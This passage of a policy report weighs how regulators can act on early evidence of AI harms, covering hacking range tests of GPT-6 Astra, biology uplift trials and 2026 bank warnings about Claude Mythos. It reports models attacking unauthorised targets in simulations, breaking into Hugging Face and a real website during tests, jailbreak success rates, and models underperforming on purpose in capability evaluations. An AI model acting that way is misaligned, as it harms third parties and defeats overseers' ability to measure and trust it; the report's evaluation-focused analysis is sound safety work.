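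The model also implies that companies won't solve the problem by themselves, because a firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this. A regulator without enough information to set those taxes could still help by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms come to light only when people use the technology. In this two-period model, the more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm. If the regulator can withdraw AI afterwards, the prospect of learning about harms is a reason to adopt it faster.

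For example, let the benefit of full adoption be 1 per period and the damage 5 if the technology is harmful, and give the second period nine-tenths of the weight of the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the probability of harm was below 20%. When use reveals the harm and the regulator can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 32%. (The manuscript's general formula has a minus sign where its derivation gives a plus, and 32% follows from the derivation.)

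The result is less clear-cut if adoption is irreversible. A regulator inclined to allow the technology should adopt it more slowly than if learning were impossible, while one inclined to forbid it may want to allow some use in order to learn more. So even in Gans's model, irreversibility can justify caution.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that a pause makes sense mainly if people can learn about the harms during it. That is a fair test, and whether a pause meets it depends on the harm. A team can test before release whether a model can break into a simulated network, so a short delay for a capability evaluation can teach the regulator something. No laboratory test can show how chatbots will affect schools over ten years. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and job losses, but learning by use is a poor way to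 find out about a weapon that could kill thousands of people the first time it works.

In another paper, Gans finds that penalties after the fact, particularly legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is less helpful if the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

Real regulators learn about a technology both as it expands and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways and may care less than the public does about the harm. The paper proves that the best policy against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can expand in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster after good news and can hold it steady after bad news, and the company is free to expand more slowly than the cap allows. Under the model's assumptions, the adaptive speed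 limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would still want to follow later.

The regulator needs to be able to enforce the cap and to judge how much good or harm the technology would do at each scale, but it does not need to know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

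## How does early evidence about an AI model differ from an early COVID study?

An early test of an AI model is usually much quicker to repeat than an early COVID study, but it measures something further from the harm officials worry about. The RECOVERY trial measured deaths, whereas most AI tests measure how many tasks a model completes, and somebody then has to judge what that result means for a hospital or a power company. The developer may also control access to the model, profit from it, and replace it before anyone has finished checking the result.

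### Five kinds of evidence

The main kinds of evidence that a model could cause serious harm are, from weakest to strongest, question benchmarks, simulated tasks, expert red-teaming, controlled uplift studies and real incidents. The order reflects how close each comes to the harm itself, so a careful benchmark can still be stronger evidence than a botched uplift study.

A benchmark can show that a model has some of the knowledge or skills an attack would need, but not that the model could combine them. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) objects that public hacking benchmarks test isolated skills, such as reproducing a known vulnerability, and often leave out the structure of a real intrusion, which starts with finding exposed services and getting a first foothold. Benchmarks also go out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but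 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The perfect score was a poor guide to how the model would do against new flaws, perhaps because the older version was too easy or because the model had seen its answers in training.

In a simulated task the model has to act, often over many steps. Success shows that it can do the whole job under the conditions the testers chose. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, worked with OpenAI on a set of 226 challenges built around real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Simulations also let testers study behaviour that would be too dangerous to allow on real systems. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used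 other AI models to simulate the entire computer environment. GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, though this result depends on how realistic the simulation was.

In expert red-teaming, skilled people try to get a model to do something harmful or to break its safeguards. If they succeed, other skilled people probably could too, but if they fail, they may have given up too soon. Companies automate some of this work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A high refusal rate is less protection than it sounds, because attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, however, and the company might close the account first.

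Experts can also use a model on a real system. Over two weeks, teams at the UK AI Security Institute used several leading models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's research platform. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The flaws were real, but there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many the staff would have found without the models.

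A controlled uplift study provides that comparison, but it is slow, and its participants are volunteers working on a harmless substitute for the real task. A determined attacker might do better than the volunteers, or might fail at a later step that the study left out. The next section covers the biology trials of this kind.

Real incidents show that something can happen outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests. In its preliminary account, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, all set to refuse fewer hacking requests than usual. The incident therefore proved that the models could attack a real company, but not that an ordinary customer could have made them do it. Some incidents involve much less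 skill. In another case, according to OpenAI, Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model exploited a basic flaw in a real website, apparently thinking it was part of the simulation.

Counts of attacks are harder to interpret. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). This is good evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster, but weak evidence that the newest models have given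 attackers new abilities. It also came only after the attacks, which is the main drawback of waiting for incidents.

### False alarms and false reassurance

False alarms come mostly from people reading too much into a success under artificial conditions. One common reason is the lack of a human baseline. A model breaking into a network in 15 hours is alarming if professionals need a month, but much less so if they need two days. Another reason is that nobody ran the same test on older models, which was the issue in the dispute over Amazon's findings about Fable 5. The task may also be easier than reality, as when the designers of a practice network leave a weak route for the model to find.

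False reassurance often comes from a weak test setup. Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk considerably. A regulator who saw only the first ranking might have restricted Mythos and ignored the other 17 models.

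Testers can also stop a test too early. A long attack uses tens of millions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and a model that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that could never have succeeded.

Some models may also underperform on purpose when tested for dangerous capabilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) cites experiments in which models did this, run by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Repeating the test does not fix the problem, because the model may hold back every time.

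Small numbers of runs can mislead in either direction. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's older ranges in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Even if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least that much better by chance nearly one time in five. The results on the industrial control range were more informative. No model had completed that range before, and the updated version did so in 3 of 10 attempts, so the earlier failures had been reassuring for only a short time.

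### The December 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a new range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test was meant to find out whether models could discover and exploit a route through a network where nobody had planted one.

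The network had separate parts for corporate, management and research systems. It had defences that many real companies use, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each computer for suspicious activity. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its design. Each model started on one machine with access to the network but no login details. Its only instruction was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. The testers switched off the safeguards that would normally limit help with hacking.

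GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%.

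How the models got into the network may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses about its defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Some press coverage emphasized that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, while people had spent five months on the test network. But the test had no human baseline. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those people were building the network, not attacking it.

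It also had a setup error. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, they started with a foothold in the network. The result is good evidence that the models can go from a foothold to control of a well-defended network, but little evidence of whether they could get the foothold themselves. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have had the same advantage.

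The network's computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or cut off suspicious connections. A competent security team would have had many chances to notice an intruder during a 15-hour run, though many real organisations have nobody monitoring their networks overnight.

| Weakness of the test | Probable effect | What a repeat should change |
|---|---|---|
| Router error | Made the task easier | Test an outside start and an existing foothold separately, as AISI plans to |
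| Nobody responding to alarms | Made the task easier | Add defenders who can block the model, and record when they detect it |
| Some Windows protections for login secrets off; updates from before September | Probably made it easier | Turn the protections on and install current updates |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search | Add cloud accounts and simulated staff |
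| GPT-5.6 Sol might have needed more time, more tokens or better prompts | May exaggerate the progress between models | Give older models a larger budget |
| No human comparison | Leaves the model's advantage over people unknown | Give professional hackers the same goal, half of them with the model |
| Safeguards off | Leaves public access untested | Run a separate test with safeguards on |

Adding defenders would be the most useful change, because their absence limits how far the result applies to real companies more than anything else in the table. It would also be better for another institute to build its own network than to borrow Zero Energy, so that the two tests don't share hidden flaws.

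Even so, the jump in capability is already fairly well confirmed, and better supported than most early evidence. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. One way to meet the threshold is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI later decided that GPT-6.2 Astra did meet it, and AISI thinks its own results support that rating. Irregular's challenges also showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used different tasks, so they are unlikely to share all the same faults, although OpenAI worked with Irregular and gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) expressly leaves open what a member of the public could do with the released model, which has tighter safeguards.

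On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, without waiting for the test to be repeated. It advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Most organisations should do that anyway, so the advice would have been sensible even if the test had been badly wrong.

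### How far testing can fall behind

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how late testers notice that AI systems have crossed a danger threshold. They put all dangerous capabilities on one scale, and each set of tests has a sensitivity, r, at each point on it. The testers' estimate of an AI system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If r is the same everywhere, the probability that testers have noticed a system x units past the threshold is:

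1 − e^(−rx)

In one example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per period. With stronger tests (r = 2), testers have an 86% chance of noticing the crossing by the time the system is one unit past the threshold, and the average lag is half a period. With weaker tests (r = 0.5), the chance is 39% and the average lag is about a period and a half. There is also a just under 10% chance that testers using the weaker tests never notice the crossing.

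Testers miss more crossings if they have good tests for moderate dangers but few for severe ones. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, for example, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40% of the time. Their average lag still falls, from about 1.5 periods to 1.27, because the average includes only the crossings that testers eventually catch, and many of the late catches have become misses. A regulator who looked only at past detections would think the testing had got faster.

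The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out. They also assume that tests never give false positives, so their model can show why warnings come late but can't be used to judge whether a particular warning is true. It is most useful for thinking about where to spend money, which they recommend dividing between tests near the current level of AI and much harder ones. They also warn that a company facing a deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false positive and then work to justify the dismissal, in which case early detection achieves nothing.

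The Zero Energy range shows how quickly a hard test can become easy. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", but models beat it the first time AISI used it. Two models now succeed in every completed run, so the range in its present form can hardly measure how much better the next model is. A range like this takes months to build and often less than a day to run, so a regulator who commissions one after the first warning has already lost most of the time that testing could have saved.

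### Where the COVID comparison breaks down

Laboratories around the world could study the coronavirus without permission from anyone who made money from it. With a closed AI model, the developer decides which outsiders may test it before release, which version they get and for how long. COVID research had a similar problem with Surgisphere, a company whose data nobody else could inspect, but for closed AI models this is normal. A developer usually has a financial reason to play down danger, though a reputation for powerful hacking tools may also attract some customers. Its admissions of danger therefore deserve more weight than its reassurances. This favours acting early when a developer reports that it can't rule out a serious capability, and waiting for outside tests when it reports that the model is safe.

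Secrecy slows confirmation too. Outsiders exposed the fraudulent ivermectin trial because they could get its data. If a model finds a way into widely used software, publishing the details before people have fixed the flaw would help attackers. An open scientific debate may therefore never happen, which is a reason to act sooner. But secrecy can also protect a mistaken finding from criticism, so a regulator should get a second team private access before doing anything drastic.

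AI models also change faster than researchers can study them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. New COVID variants, by comparison, did not each make an effective treatment like dexamethasone useless. Rapid change in AI mostly weakens reassuring results. If an older model could do something dangerous, its successor probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability, but an older model's failure is weak evidence that its successor will also fail. This is a reason to act on early alarms and treat early reassurance as temporary.

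On the other hand, repeating an AI test can be cheap. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, and a team with enough computers could finish them within a few days. The RECOVERY trial needed thousands of patients and several months. Where a suitable test already exists, this is a reason to wait a few days for a second result before imposing anything burdensome. The same reasoning does not apply to uplift studies, which need human participants and take much longer.

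The most important difference is that the virus was already spreading when governments had to decide. If a company keeps a new model private while outsiders test it, the public is mostly protected during the wait. The company loses revenue and defenders lose a useful tool, but these losses don't grow several-fold each week, as infections did in March 2020. Officials can therefore usually wait for better evidence before a model is released, provided it stays private until they have it. The protection is incomplete, since one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion had not been released. The argument for waiting is weaker once a model is in public use, though even then harm may not grow as fast as an epidemic.

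This argument for patience also stops applying when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can undo the release. The permanence of the release is a reason to act on weaker evidence just before publication than at any other time. Afterwards, restricting the developer achieves little, and officials can do more good by helping possible victims protect themselves.

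## What happened when early warnings about AI and biological weapons were tested?

The first public warnings that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons came in 2023, but nobody published a large laboratory trial of the idea until February 2026. In that trial, novices with AI did no better overall than novices with only the internet, though it was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards in 2025, which was a reasonable precaution even though neither company had proof that its models were dangerous.

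### From a class exercise to controlled studies

In June 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic. The students got a worrying amount of relevant information. But no comparison group used only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added.

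Two studies in January 2024 did have control groups, though both tested only written work. The American research organisation RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Expert judges found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biologists and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

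### Safeguards without proof

By the spring of 2025, companies could no longer reassure people that their models knew less than experts. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in specialised laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company had designed this level for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use biological or similar weapons. It did not claim that Opus 4 could do so. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, quotes the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3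 risks is not possible".

OpenAI made much the same decision in July for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* treats the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which means it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this and called its approach precautionary.

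Both companies used classifiers to block dangerous conversations about biology, but these had drawbacks for users. When Anthropic's researchers tried an early version on ordinary traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model rose by nearly 24%.

Later safeguards were more intrusive. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some questions about biology and hacking to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. Biologists presumably ran into it much more often than the average user. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept those on sensitive fields such as virology. Biomedical researchers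 can now apply for access to the less restricted Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### How good were the companies' own tests?

Ho and Berg examined eight AI companies' biology tests and found that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could help amateurs build a biological weapon. Question-answering benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low score on these benchmarks is fairly reassuring, since a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much in a laboratory. But models were by then getting high scores on nearly all of them, and a high score is ambiguous because real work is much messier than answering questions.

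Companies described many of their other tests too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. In one, Anthropic compared plans that people wrote with and without its model, and set its level of serious concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. They scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme.

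The tests also mostly did not cover hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider major obstacles. Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic was "largely justified", because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out. They expected that answering the sceptics would require laboratory trials.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, an American research non-profit, began such a trial that same month. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly dividing 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

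The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions. The five tasks covered general skills that virologists use, and the only virus involved was harmless. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

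The completion rates below are from Hong and colleagues and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

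Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with AI. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, a significant difference (P = 0.02).

Most experts had expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the main outcome before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. "Superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions but usually no expertise in the subject, predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, so officials who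 had relied on them alone would have got the most alarming forecast.

### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

The AI group's success rate on the main outcome was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The forecasters had expected AI to slightly more than double the success rate, which is within that interval. Their clearest mistake was expecting far more people to succeed than did.

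Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

These figures show how far the trial should change somebody's mind. Suppose a regulator had thought there was a 20% chance that the models tripled novices' odds of success and an 80% chance that they made no difference. A non-significant result lowers the 20% to about 7%. If the feared effect was only a doubling, the result lowers it to about 14%. (The AI group actually did slightly worse on the main outcome, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a benefit.)

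The forecasters' views on the wider danger also changed only modestly. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimated chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The results also showed signs of a small benefit. When the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The one significant difference in success rates, 80% against 63% for growing cells, covers only participants who attended nearly every session. It also needs caution, because those participants may have differed between the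 two groups in ways that randomisation no longer balanced.

The trial suggests that a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design, but an independent repeat would still be useful.

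### Why did the models help so little?

One explanation is that text is a poor way to teach manual skills, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Another is that novices didn't know how to get good help from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one.

A later analysis suggests that the models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's chat logs and notebooks for the DNA task. The original records suggested that 56 people had chosen suitable materials but only 12 of them (21%) had finished, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

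Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This makes a larger effect in a future trial more likely, but doesn't show that there would be one. The 29 people who chose correctly may already have been more able, and better advice from a model may still not be enough for someone to succeed in the lab. However, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that governments shouldn't rely on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest forms need only basic skills.

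Studies of computer-based work have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

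The UK AI Security Institute's finding that AI greatly improved novices' written protocols fits the same pattern. The other laboratory evidence is limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with an internet-only control group, but its ten participants were too few to support firm conclusions.

### What the trial means for the models of late 2026

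The trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out six months later, which was quick by the standards of the field. In medical AI research, the median randomised trial tests a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026).

By December 2026 the models in the trial were several generations old, so a regulator can't use its results to show that today's models are safe. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest model about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for experts. But models that already outscored virologists gave novices in the trial little measurable help, so a regulator can't infer much about laboratory work from such scores, or use them to show that today's models would make a novice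 dangerous.

The trial also leaves other questions open. The researchers switched the classifiers off, so the trial did not test whether safeguards work. It included no experienced biologists, who could judge a model's advice better and might gain more from it. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Companies now express more concern about their models than they did in 2025. In its *System Card* (2026), published in September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It placed the model below the next threshold, which concerns replacing the rare expertise needed for new weapons, but "with some uncertainty". In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and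 Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It gave ChatGPT agent the same rating 16 months earlier. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic experts who tested the model for OpenAI and found it weak at coming up with new kinds of threat. SecureBio found no step change in the model's biological abilities.

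These ratings are mostly the companies' own judgments, and no published laboratory trial confirms them. But outside testers can find faults that are easy to fix. With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only about 2% of one set of hazardous requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. The classifiers planned for the public product had blocked these requests throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection. OpenAI did not need to wait for another team to repeat the test, because the change caused almost no inconvenience to legitimate users.

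### Were the 2025 precautions reasonable?

The precautions were justified, mainly because they were light and easy to adjust. In the spring of 2025, the companies knew that models had outscored virologists on a difficult test and that, in small trials, people wrote somewhat better plans with a model's help. Nobody had good evidence about whether models helped with laboratory work. But a successful attack with a contagious pathogen could kill a great many people, so even a very small probability of danger was enough to justify a modest filter, and nobody could confidently have said the probability was lower than that.

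Waiting for the trial would have meant about nine more months with weaker protection, and the companies still would not have had a clear answer. The result doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary or that they prevented an attack.

However, "we can't rule it out" is a weak standard, because it is true of almost any capable model. It can justify a filter that blocks a small share of requests, but a long halt to releases or a ban on biology questions would need better evidence. It also includes no criterion for relaxing a safeguard, so a company should say in advance what result would lead it to do so. The filters do little good if an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere.

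## How did governments act on unconfirmed reports of AI hacking ability in 2026?

Officials in North America acted at least twice in 2026 on early reports that an AI model could help hackers. In April, US and Canadian financial authorities warned banks about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, relying largely on the company's claims. In June, the US Commerce Department issued an order that took two newer Anthropic models offline after a report that users could get past the safeguards on one of them. Although hardly anyone outside Anthropic had checked the evidence, the April warning was a good decision because it imposed so little burden. The June order was premature and badly designed, although a pause of a few days would have been defensible.

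### The April warnings

On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of five of the largest American banks. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Mueller (2026) reported for Semafor that Bessent's worries about AI came partly from the threat to the systems banks use to send money.

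Canadian officials met the country's big banks three days later, and the finance ministry said Mythos had "hastened" the meeting (CP24 (2026)). Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), planned no short-term changes to its guidelines, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). On April 29, OSFI sent a bulletin to the technology and risk chiefs of banks and insurers in an email that named Mythos (Stanciuc (2026), *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

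OSFI's bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests measures that institutions "can consider" under existing guidelines: installing security updates faster, tightening login checks, dividing networks so that an intruder can't move around freely, and testing backups. However, OSFI notes that frequent updates can themselves cause outages.

### What did the warnings rest on?

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% were still unpatched. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks that Anthropic-class AI now poses a systemic cyber* points out that officials' alarm was based on these materials from the company. Outsiders could not easily check the claim, because publishing a list of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. None of Anthropic's published examples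 concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as a victim's bank.

Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before the announcement, so the officials may have known more than the public. The company was also giving up revenue by holding the model back, which makes the warning somewhat more credible.

The UK government's AI Security Institute published the first detailed outside measurements later in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step break-in test, which would take a person about 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus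 4.6.

These tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance, but they did not verify Anthropic's count of flaws in real software or show that the model could break into a large bank. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the practice networks had no active defenders. Quinn therefore wrote that the "jury is still out" on whether Mythos was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described.

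That was a fair reading of the evidence, but it did little to undermine the warning. Officials were asking banks to strengthen their defences, which is sensible when a model can beat weak defences and nobody knows how it would do against strong ones. The tests also probably understated the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when they reached the institute's computing limit.

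By May, the reassuring part of the evidence was out of date because a newer version of Mythos Preview had beaten both of the institute's practice networks. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

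Some support also came from JPMorgan, one of the first companies with access to the model. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed" (The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026)). He had little reason to flatter Anthropic, but his remark is weak confirmation because it included no numbers.

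The warning needed little confirmation. If a successful attack on an unprepared bank would cost 50 times as much as an unnecessary round of security work, action is justified once the probability of a real danger exceeds about 2%. Anthropic's claim alone put the probability above that.

### Why did the Federal Reserve lack access?

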